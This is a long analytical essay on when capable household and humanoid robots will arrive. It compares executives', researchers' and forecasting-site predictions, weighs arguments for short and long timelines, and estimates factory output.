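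In his latest forecast, at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected large-scale production of humanoid robots in about the fourth quarter of 2027 and the first deliveries outside the company around the end of that year (刘, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), the first robots will do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, and later ones will work in homes as production grows. Musk also expects humanoids to bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long run, which gives him a strong reason to sound confident.

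In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk said that Tesla would be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027. Ensegundos.do's *Elon Musk pone fecha a Optimus* (2026) still reported that target in September. Musk has moved the forecast from the public to industrial customers without changing the year, which makes it easier to meet because a factory robot can work behind a fence under trained staff.

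The date also depends on problems that Tesla hasn't solved. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk listed them on an October earnings call as the robot's AI, its electromechanical design and its durability, including making sure it doesn't wear out after a month. He expected to solve them around the end of 2027, when he also expected deliveries to begin, so the schedule leaves no time for delays. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, adds that Musk told investors not to expect large-scale sales in 2027, and that Tesla published no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue. On the same call, Musk said a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed would appear within a month or two, which means by about 21 December 2026.

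Huang's forecast, made in January 2026, expires at the end of December 2026, before Musk's delivery date. It is hard to score because "human-level" could refer to one ability or to all of them. A robot has already run 100 metres faster than any person, but no robot comes close to a person's range of manual skills. His forecast about factories is easier to check, although he didn't say how many robots would count as wide use.

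Levine was reluctant to name a year for a household robot. In the interview with Patel, he first said only that it would probably take less than ten years. When Patel asked whether his median was more than five, Levine answered that "five is a good median". That gives an even chance of success by 2030, so arrival in 2034 would be no surprise. Patel also suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work. Levine didn't accept this as a forecast, and said he wasn't prepared to estimate what share of physical labour robots could do. His 2030 median therefore applies to the household robot, and treating it as a date for replacing manual workers relies on Patel's inference.

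Levine also made a shorter-term forecast, hoping that within one or two years a robot would be competently doing a job that people really wanted done for them. DYNA's towel folding for commercial customers arguably already meets that description, though the robot comes from another company and does a narrow job.

Wang's forecast has changed the most. TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026) reports that in July he expected a "ChatGPT moment" for robots in two to three years at the earliest. On 20 August he repeated that range and added that it could take five to ten years at the slowest. TechNews put the two to three years in its headline, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, presented the August statement as cautious. Wang made that statement a day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading.

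By mid-October Wang thought the turning point could come within a year or two. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) quotes him crediting OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree was testing on its robots. He suggested that GPT-7 might remove the remaining obstacles. In less than two months the end of his range had moved from 2036 to 2028, a very large revision to base on one model.

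His target is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a robot just meets it, and fails at everything in the other 20% of settings. Its overall success rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$$

so it fails more than a third of the time, about seven times the failure rate that Manifold's question allows. Such a robot would be impressively general, but few households could rely on it. Wang himself separates the two, since he expects large-scale use to wait for improvements in generalisation and efficiency over "the next few years".

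Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts have different targets. Brooks's earliest date for an expensive home robot falls in the same year as Levine's median for a fully autonomous one, but Brooks's date, set in 2018, was a lower limit for a robot that could merely find its way around. He now thinks even that date is in danger of being too early, because by mid-2026 he had seen no laboratory demonstration in a realistic home. Levine and Hurst disagree more directly. Their estimates for work in homes are about six years apart, although they both work for companies that would gain from an early date.

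### Forecasts by groups

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single estimate. Manifold is a market that mostly uses play money, where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price serves as a probability. Users of both sites forecast when someone will develop a "reliable and general household robot".

In the autumn of 2025, Metaculus' estimate for a household robot was August 2032. It appeared beside a harder question, Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general* (2024), about a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy. By November, the household estimate listed with Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available, at a price* (2022) was four months earlier, April 2032. Together, the forecasters gave a one in four chance of success before March 2029 and the same chance that it would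 take until 2038 or later.

Metaculus users have also forecast narrower targets, in questions such as *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video cost under $20,000* and *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. A date for Tesla's robots appears with another Metaculus question, *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024). Two more questions, written for the site by the forecaster exmateriae, appear in *Questions by exmateriae*. Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* covers one of the tasks that Epoch AI placed in early research.

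| Question | Site | Date of estimate | Estimate | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus | November 2025 | April 2032 | 53 |
| The same, before 2030 | Manifold | December 2025 | 49% | 640 |
| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video, before 2030 | Metaculus | July 2026 | 74% | 112 |
| Robots on sale that can assemble IKEA furniture, before 2030 | Manifold | October 2025 | 33% | 54 |
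| Tesla's humanoid available to US consumers | Metaculus | Autumn 2025 | May 2029 | 161 |
| Robots on sale that can build a PC | Metaculus | June 2026 | August 2030 | 19 |
| Robots that can build a small house | Metaculus | December 2026 | August 2032 | 16 |
| A $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing, before 2031 | Metaculus | December 2026 | 80% | 31 |
| Robot on sale that can change a nappy | Metaculus | November 2025 | July 2041 | 18 |

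Some of these groups are tiny, so a few new forecasters could move the estimate for house building by years. Outdated forecasts can also remain in the estimates. In the autumn of 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when robots would match a kindergartner at building with LEGO was March 2027. The 25th percentile was April 2025, so about a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed.

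Manifold's market has more participants, but its price has fluctuated. It stood at 67% in January 2025, 52% in July, 53% in November and 49% in December. Shortly before the January figure, a trader had asked why the price had jumped from 40% to 60% since August, so the fall during 2025 mostly reversed a rise in late 2024. When another trader asked why the price hadn't risen over the year, someone replied that people's timelines had lengthened in general. Traders also argued about a video of Figure's latest robot. One saw almost all the required skills in it, while others objected that the company could have set up the tasks and filmed several takes.

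Prices in a small market also depend on who has money to spend. In December one trader offered to buy a large number of shares at 46% and said they would buy up to 70% if they had unlimited play money. If a few such traders had held larger balances, the price would have been higher without any new evidence about robots.

In October 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally for* (2024), expected customers to buy 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Even if every humanoid went to a home, annual sales would have to grow 2.2-fold each year from the 82,000 projected for 2026 to reach that total by the end of 2030. That is slower than the growth projected from 2024 to 2026, but such growth is harder to sustain at larger volumes. The total would still be enough for only a small fraction of the world's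 households.

### How wording changes the answer

Two of these forecasts seem to point in opposite directions. Manifold's estimate for a household robot before 2030 fell from 67% to 49% during 2025. Metaculus's estimate for a robot under $20,000 that learns from video rose from about 45% in late 2025 to 74% in July 2026.

The second target is easier in important ways, because its title specifies a price, a product on sale and one ability, but no failure rate. The G1 already costs less than $20,000, while NEO, at exactly $20,000, would narrowly miss the price requirement. Metaculus lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the reasons for the high estimate, which suggests that some forecasters expect a generous ruling.

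However, the two changes are weak evidence about wording because they happened at different times. Most of the rise on Metaculus came after November 2025, when the estimate was 50%. The reasons listed for the rise include π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, so real progress may explain much of it.

Estimates from the same site in the same month make a fairer comparison. In November 2025, Metaculus put a quarter of its probability for a household robot before March 2029 and half before April 2032, 37 months later. If the probability was spread evenly over those months, the chance of success before 2030 was about

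$$25\% + 25\% \times \frac{10}{37} \approx 32\%$$

compared with 50% for the cheap robot that learns from video. Wording therefore accounts for a difference of about 18 points. The choice of crowd matters just as much, because Manifold's traders gave the household robot 53% in the same month, about 21 points more than this estimate for Metaculus.

Small details in a question's criteria can shift its forecast date by years. The forecast for a robot that changes nappies is nine years later than the one for a general household robot, although changing nappies is only one household job. The nappy question requires a robot that is on sale to the public and safe with a baby, whereas Manifold's household question doesn't require the robot to be on sale. One trader argued that it must be on sale because it needs satisfied users, but others replied that a rental or a private arrangement would do.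 The title of the IKEA question refers to robots before 2030, but its text allows the creator to judge them by what they can do in December 2030.

The same problem affects academic surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the 69-year difference must come from how people respond to the two questions. These two dates are the survey's closest equivalent to a forecast for replacing manual labour, but they are too inconsistent to be used as one. The survey also predates nearly all the VLA models described here.

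### How earlier forecasts turned out

Musk's first forecast for Optimus was correct, but his production forecasts have been less accurate. In August 2021 he said Tesla would probably have a prototype in 2022, and the company showed one walking in September 2022. In April 2022 he hoped to start production in 2023. In July 2024 he wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he said Tesla planned to build about 10,000 robots that year but would more likely build several thousand. By October 2026 Tesla was still planning to build its first 10,000 to 20,000, so that they could practise tasks and collect training data.

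The date for outside customers has therefore slipped by at least a year in the 29 months since July 2024. If it kept slipping at that rate, the first deliveries would come in about October 2028 rather than at the end of 2027. This estimate is rough because it uses only two statements and ignores a production line that didn't exist in 2024. It is still a better guide than the latest stated date, and it is a few months earlier than the Metaculus estimate for sales to consumers.

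Brooks has recorded his predictions more carefully than most forecasters. He published dated lists in January 2018 and has marked them in public every year since. He concludes that they have held up well, though he was slightly too optimistic overall. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and that none would routinely carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. In mid-2026 he marked both predictions correct early because nobody had a solid demonstration of either.

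That record is good but easy to overrate, because most of these predictions take the form "no earlier than". Brooks will be right whether the parcel robot arrives in 2029 or 2070. Such forecasts help to reject claims that something will happen next year, but they don't help much in estimating when it will happen. The few predictions that give a latest date are easier to get wrong, and he missed one of them because regular suborbital tourist flights did not start by 2026.

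Brooks also scores his own predictions, which leaves room for judgement. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. Waymo already carries passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, so many people would mark that prediction wrong. Brooks keeps it open because people can intervene remotely, and because the car he recently took home dropped him somewhere else. Household robots could cause the same disagreement. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, and Figure tested its robot in 30 rented homes after his mid-2026 review. Whether that test counts depends on how much clutter and how many stairs he requires.

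For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. The median forecasts were that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker by about 2022, and assemble any LEGO set from its instructions by about 2024. Both dates have passed. Robots now fold simple items reliably, but usually more slowly than people. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters did not expect a robot to match a kindergartner at LEGO until 2027.

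The researchers were too optimistic about some physical tasks, but apparently not about running. They expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets by about 2028. After the 100-metre result in Beijing, that date looks reasonable and may even prove late. This difference fits the earlier comparison of walking and handling.

Sceptics have sometimes been too pessimistic. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he set his 15 chores in September 2025. Robots achieved single successes sooner than he expected, but their average success rate of 52% doesn't yet contradict his 15-year estimate.

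The *State of AI* report, an annual review of the industry, wrongly predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find paying uses. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier. The report's writers still think their doubts about the product may prove right, but they hadn't expected investors to pay for the chance of useful work before seeing evidence of it.

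They now recommend that every forecast specify whether it concerns technical ability, repeat deployment, the economics of each robot or investor interest. The Metaculus figures show why, since forecasters are much more confident of a $500 billion manufacturing project before 2031 than of a reliable household robot by then. To judge commercial success, the writers plan to track contract renewals, how much customers use their robots, how often people have to intervene, and maintenance costs. Apart from Manifold's 5% limit on failures, none of the forecasts in either table includes a number for any of these measures.

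## From evidence to dates: the arguments for short and long timelines

No series of robot success rates is long or consistent enough to extrapolate when capable robots will arrive, so forecasters rely on arguments about future progress. Three of these arguments support short timelines and three support long ones.

### Robots that learn on the job

Sergey Levine thinks the date to watch is when robots start gathering useful data at work, rather than when someone finishes a household robot. His case, as he put it to Patel, has four steps:

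1. Within a year or two, a robot will do one job well enough that people want it done.
2. A working robot records its mistakes and people's corrections, and developers can use both to improve it.
3. Owners give a better robot a wider range of jobs, which supplies new kinds of data.
4. Enough rounds of this produce a robot that can run a household.

DYNA's towel-folding robots arguably satisfy premise 1. Patel objected to premise 2 because millions of people already used language models, but the models had not learned every job in the economy as a result. Levine replied that developers already run the loop manually by studying how people use their models and then changing the models. He thinks automating this is difficult in its details but not impossible.

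He also compared robots with coding assistants, which began by completing half a function and then took on larger pieces of work. A robot might likewise start by making coffee and end up running the coffee shop. Coding assistants have continued to improve. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But that figure doesn't show that data from users caused the improvement, much of which may have come from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

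Premise 3 is more doubtful. Brooks notes that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. They have covered far more household floor than any humanoid, but they haven't learned to do other chores. The comparison is a little unfair, because a vacuum cleaner without arms can't record how to pick up a plate, but it suggests that the kind of work robots do matters more than how many of them do it. Levine partly agrees. He said that going from 10 tasks to 100 takes more of the same data, but that his company didn't yet know which data would make a robot robust, fast and sensible in rare situations.

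The argument also holds only if the loop adds data quickly. If failures fall with the square root of the amount of data, cutting them tenfold takes 100 times as much data. A tenfold cut would bring Figure's 44% failure rate in unfamiliar homes down to 4.4%, just inside the 5% limit in Manifold's question. If the total data doubled every year, this would take 6.6 years and be complete in mid-2033. If it doubled every six months, the date would be early 2030. Meeting Levine's median would therefore require something like the faster rate, and nobody has measured whether the square-root rule holds.

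### From language to movement

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to follow the same course as language models:

1. Language models became capable by imitating huge amounts of text and then practising with RL.
2. The same kind of network can learn to control a robot in the same way.
3. Robots can get enough varied data and practice.

Vedder divides the history of language models into scraping the web (2019 to 2023), choosing better examples (2023 to 2024) and RL (since 2024), and places robots between the first two stages. Taken literally, this comparison puts robots about three years behind. If they advanced at the pace language models did, they would reach the equivalent of today's language models around the end of 2029.

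The best new evidence for premise 2 is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the results after five attempts astonishingly good. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes further tests. Given a video of a person doing a new task, Astra repeated it with a robot arm on the first try. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

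Astra is also very slow. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that Astra takes 18.56 seconds to make a single decision, and that putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. A walking policy has 20 milliseconds per decision, so Astra would need to be about 930 times faster to replace one. But a small, fast policy can move the joints while Astra decides what to do. When Astra only reviewed the movements that a VLA model proposed, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% with no retraining.

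It is less clear what Astra's success proves, because sources disagree about how it was trained. Huxiu says the model had no special training for robots, but according to Vedder, OpenAI trained it on teleoperation recordings and first-person video. If Vedder is right, Astra shows that robot data works well inside a large general model, but provides little evidence about whether language skill transfers to manipulation. A test by the data company Toloka also suggests that language alone is not enough. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 90% of the time at selecting objects when it controlled the robot from camera images. When it chose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version of the task.

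Levine himself suggests that text might be a special case because people write about what matters to them, whereas a video of a street shows clouds and water as well as pedestrians. Models that predict video have not gained the general abilities of models trained on text. He answers that a robot has a job to do, which determines what it should look for. Similarly, a person who watches sport for a year learns little tennis, but they would watch differently if they knew they would have to play.

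Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. Language models could learn something from almost every new web page, but robots have no comparable supply of data. Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor" and proposes turning recordings of real places into simulations, training policies there with RL, and transferring them to real robots. This is promising for rigid objects, but simulators still handle cloth and fine touch badly.

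Robots may need less data if they can recombine skills they have already learned. One of Levine's laundry robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and threw the second back in the bin when it got in the way. Nobody had expected this, and the robot did it every time his team repeated the situation. A test with an air fryer was less encouraging, because the robot needed coaching to combine movements it could already make.

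Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, makes the broader objection that neural networks and RL could reach a limit, as steam engines did. Steam engines transformed one industry after another for about 200 years, but they lost out in cars and never suited aeroplanes. This is a good reason to fund other methods, but a weak argument about dates, because it applies equally to every successful technology and Brooks says nobody knows when the limit will come.

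### AI that does the research

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Extending this to robots takes four premises:

1. AI will soon do AI research as well as the best people.
2. That research will quickly make AI more capable in general.
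3. Better AI will remove most of what now holds robots back.
4. Physical trials will not slow the gains much.

Patel supports premise 1 by pointing out that a computer can check the results of much AI research, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

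The dispute over premise 2 is about how far such gains spread. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs, which would make experiments easier without making the models very different in kind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will speed itself up in this way within three years, with no increase in computing power. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 is still worse than people at almost everything but better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and that AI researchers could compress that much progress into one year. Even Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry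 at roughly human speed in 2027.

Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about premise 3. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they discuss AI that could maintain and expand its own hardware if every person died, a much harder target than a household robot. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20.

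Cotra believes that humanoids are not very useful today mainly because they lack good control, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Lee answers that robot hands are nowhere near as capable as human hands, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless however clever it is. Teleoperation can help settle this disagreement, as it did for touch. If an expert can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job. By that test, Cotra is right about moving objects between tables and opening doors, and Lee is right about the dress shirt with its narrow sleeve.

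Lee adds that textbooks leave out much practical knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI could learn those jobs through RL, or read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. But trial and error in a factory requires physical trials, so her reply makes premise 4 more important.

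Some steps in robotics research depend on physical trials much more than others:

| Step | Does it wait for a real robot? |
|---|---|
| Writing training code and rewards | No |
| Turning recordings into a simulated scene | Only for the recordings |
| Measuring friction, motor delay and touch | Yes, usually for hours |
| Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts | Yes, but many robots can share the attempts |
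| Finding out how long a hand lasts | Yes, and extra robots help little |

AI already does some of the work in the first two rows. In one test Huxiu describes, a researcher gave Astra camera views and movement data from a real robot, and Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and worked out the physical settings for a simulator.

Reliability tests can go faster with more robots. Three thousand trials of a ten-minute chore take three weeks on one robot, but about a day on 20. Tests of wear are harder to shorten. The hand described earlier, which closes 1.4 million times in a working year, could close that many times in 17 days on a test rig, at once a second. But the test would leave out the effects of a year of grease, dust and ageing rubber.

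If a fraction $p$ of a project is work that AI makes $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If software work takes 60% of a project's time and robot trials take 40%, speeding up the software work tenfold makes the project 2.2 times faster. Even instant software work would make it only 2.5 times faster. Better algorithms could beat this limit by reducing the number of trials, as HIL-SERL's few hours of practice suggest. But they can't eliminate trials because, as Levine points out, a system can rehearse with experience it invents but can't learn anything new about the world from it.

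### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers. It was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People who expect a long wait for robots often build on this:

1. Computers find perception and movement harder than reasoning.
2. The reason is evolution, which refined the senses and movement over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
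3. Skilled movement will therefore remain hard for a long time.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes all three claims and quotes passages in which Moravec made the first two.

On premise 1, Narayanan says that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that AI researchers notice only the tasks that fit it. It doesn't fit noughts and crosses, which is easy for both people and computers, or predicting hit songs, which is hard for both. One of the essay's readers replied that the paradox was never meant to cover every task, only to point out an irony. That may be a fair defence of Moravec, but it would mean that the paradox can't support a forecast.

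Another reader replied, more convincingly, that a chess position fits in 32 bytes, at half a byte per square, while no practical amount of data could fully describe a flower. Physical work does involve more information, but a robot that picks the flower needs only a little of it, such as where the stem is and how hard to squeeze.

Narayanan doubts premise 2 because reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate, easier skill. Recent robots give another reason for doubt. They have already beaten the human record over 100 metres but still struggle to peel an orange, although animals were running long before any of them had hands that could do so. If difficulty came from evolutionary age, running should be the harder skill.

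Narayanan cites computer vision against premise 3. It was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly made computers much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that advance before Moravec's book appeared. Narayanan concludes that it is "false comfort" to assume robotics will improve slowly. The example also supports longer timelines, though, since those ideas took about 25 years to produce the improvement.

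Whether a computer can check the result may be a better guide to what AI learns quickly. Narayanan suggests this is why AI mastered chess before law, and Patel relies on the same idea to predict fast progress in AI research. The idea also fits robots: AlphaNIST learned twenty assembly tasks from a rule about the last millimetre, but nobody has a comparable rule for judging whether a living room is tidy.

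### The wait for self-driving cars

Patel asked Levine why robots wouldn't repeat the history of self-driving cars. The argument behind the question is roughly this:

1. Cars drove themselves in convincing demonstrations long before they carried many paying passengers.
2. Rare situations, which the demonstrations did not include, caused most of the delay.
3. Homes contain at least as many rare situations as roads.
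4. Household robots therefore face a similar delay.

The history of self-driving cars is not in dispute. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and rode in one of Google's in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. It still depends on three groups of people: one answers passengers' calls, one sends instructions to cars that need guidance, and one goes out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Lee recalls that Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

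Levine accepts that manipulation is in some ways much harder than driving, but he thinks the comparison fails because a robot's mistakes are usually less serious. Parents let children wash dishes unsupervised but would not let a teenager learn to drive alone. A robot that handled 50 dishes a day and broke one in 1,000, at $5 each, would cost its owner about $90 a year in breakages, which many people would accept. A taxi that crashed on one trip in 1,000 would be taken off the road within days. Robots can therefore start work while less reliable and learn from their errors. Levine adds that developers in 2009 lacked today's vision systems and had no way to give a car the common sense to understand a "slippery floor" sign.

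Robots whose mistakes do little harm may still spread slowly. Starship's wheeled delivery robots carry lunches at four miles an hour, so their mistakes are rarely serious. Lee saw them working well on a university campus six years ago and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. Some household robots could also seriously hurt someone by making a mistake, much as a self-driving car could, if they lift an elderly person or use a gas hob.

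Even if the comparison holds, the date it gives depends on which point in the history of self-driving cars corresponds to Figure's test in 30 homes. Robots would reach Waymo's present scale in about 2040 if that point is Brooks's ride in 2012, or in 2065 if it is the Munich car of 1987.

### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks's essay of 1 August 2026 generalises from cases like Waymo. Besides the research, deployment and economic time scales described earlier, he includes hype, which can grow and fade within a few years. During a boom, improvements arrive every six months or so, and people mistake that pace for the speed of the whole process. Applied to robots, the argument is:

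1. New technologies have taken decades to get from a research idea to mass adoption.
2. Robots will be no faster.
3. Mass adoption of capable robots is therefore still decades away.

Brooks's examples span decades. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition only in 2012. Unix dates from 1969, and Microsoft adopted its free descendant Linux in 2012.

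One reader accepted the history but asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to 10 years. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and said everyone had made it in all his examples. His answer is weak because he picked those examples knowing how they had turned out. Epoch AI lists some faster cycles. The United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years during the Second World War, and the war in Ukraine led makers of small drones to expand from workshop production to more than two million drones a year. Governments at war paid for both, so they are poor models for dishwashing robots, but they do show that hardware can spread quickly when buyers are desperate for it.

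Brooks's numbers also conflict less with the early forecasts than his tone suggests. The main disagreement is over how quickly robots will spread once they work. If we count from OpenAI's robot hand in 2018, Brooks's 10 to 20 years of research on learned dexterity would end between 2028 and 2038, which includes Levine's 2030. His further 20 years or more for adoption would then end in 2048 at the earliest.

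### How fast factories could build them

A robot that can do most manual work would change little if only a few thousand existed. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. It considers that rate abnormal, because so few are made and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

To see what a surge in demand could do, Epoch AI assumes robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027 and money is then no obstacle. It also assumes people run the expansion without help from superintelligent AI or robots that build robots. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although converting a car plant can take under a year.

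The tightest limit on parts is the supply of *reducers*, the precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a basic humanoid needs six, so present supply allows at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer goes to them. If dexterous hands like Tesla's current design, with roughly 50 actuators each, became normal, the number of reducers per robot could triple and the limit would fall to about 170,000.

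Under these assumptions, Epoch AI considers production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but thinks more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

As an example, consider how long it would take to build 100 million humanoids. If annual output starts at $P_0$ and grows by a factor $m$ each year, the total after $n$ more years is

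$$F = P_0\,\frac{m^{\,n+1}-1}{m-1}$$

With $P_0 = 16{,}000$ in 2025 and output doubling every nine months, the annual growth factor $m$ is 2.52. Factories would make about 1.6 million robots in 2030, at the low end of Epoch AI's achievable range, and cumulative production would pass 100 million in 2034. Doubling every six months would move that date up to 2032, but factories would have to make 16 million robots in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks would take unusual luck. Doubling once a year would delay it until 2037.

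These totals include robots that have worn out. At the nine-month doubling rate this hardly matters at first, because about 94% of the robots would be less than three years old. Once growth stopped, if each robot lasted three years, keeping 100 million in service would take about 33 million new ones a year. The repair problem Lee raises therefore affects the eventual size of the fleet more than the date it first becomes large.

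The calculation also assumes that customers keep buying, which they will do only if the robots are useful. Humanoid production may not limit the supply of household robots, since a household robot could be a pair of arms on a wheeled base. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 robot arms a year, although many are industrial machines unsuited to homes. Levine says the arms his company uses cost about $3,000 each, a tenth of what he paid when he started his university laboratory.

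### The premises in dispute

Most of the disagreement in each argument comes down to one premise, and for each there is something to watch for:

| Argument | Premise that carries most of the disagreement | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Working robots gather data that improves them | Experience at one job widens the range of jobs a robot can do | Robots that work at one job get better at others |
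| Methods for language will work for movement | Simulated practice can make up for the lack of an internet of robot data | Policies from simulated homes succeed with real cloth and tight fits |
| AI research will speed up robotics | Software holds robots back more than hands, wear and physical testing do | Experts can do most chores by teleoperating current robots |
| Moravec's paradox | What has been hard for computers will stay hard | Robots improve quickly, or fail to, at chores their developers didn't choose |
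| Self-driving cars | Rare situations will delay robots as much as cars, even though most mistakes cost less | The time robots take to go from 99% to 99.9% success in ordinary homes |
| Brooks's time scales | Robots will spread no faster than earlier machines did | How soon the first paying customers order more |
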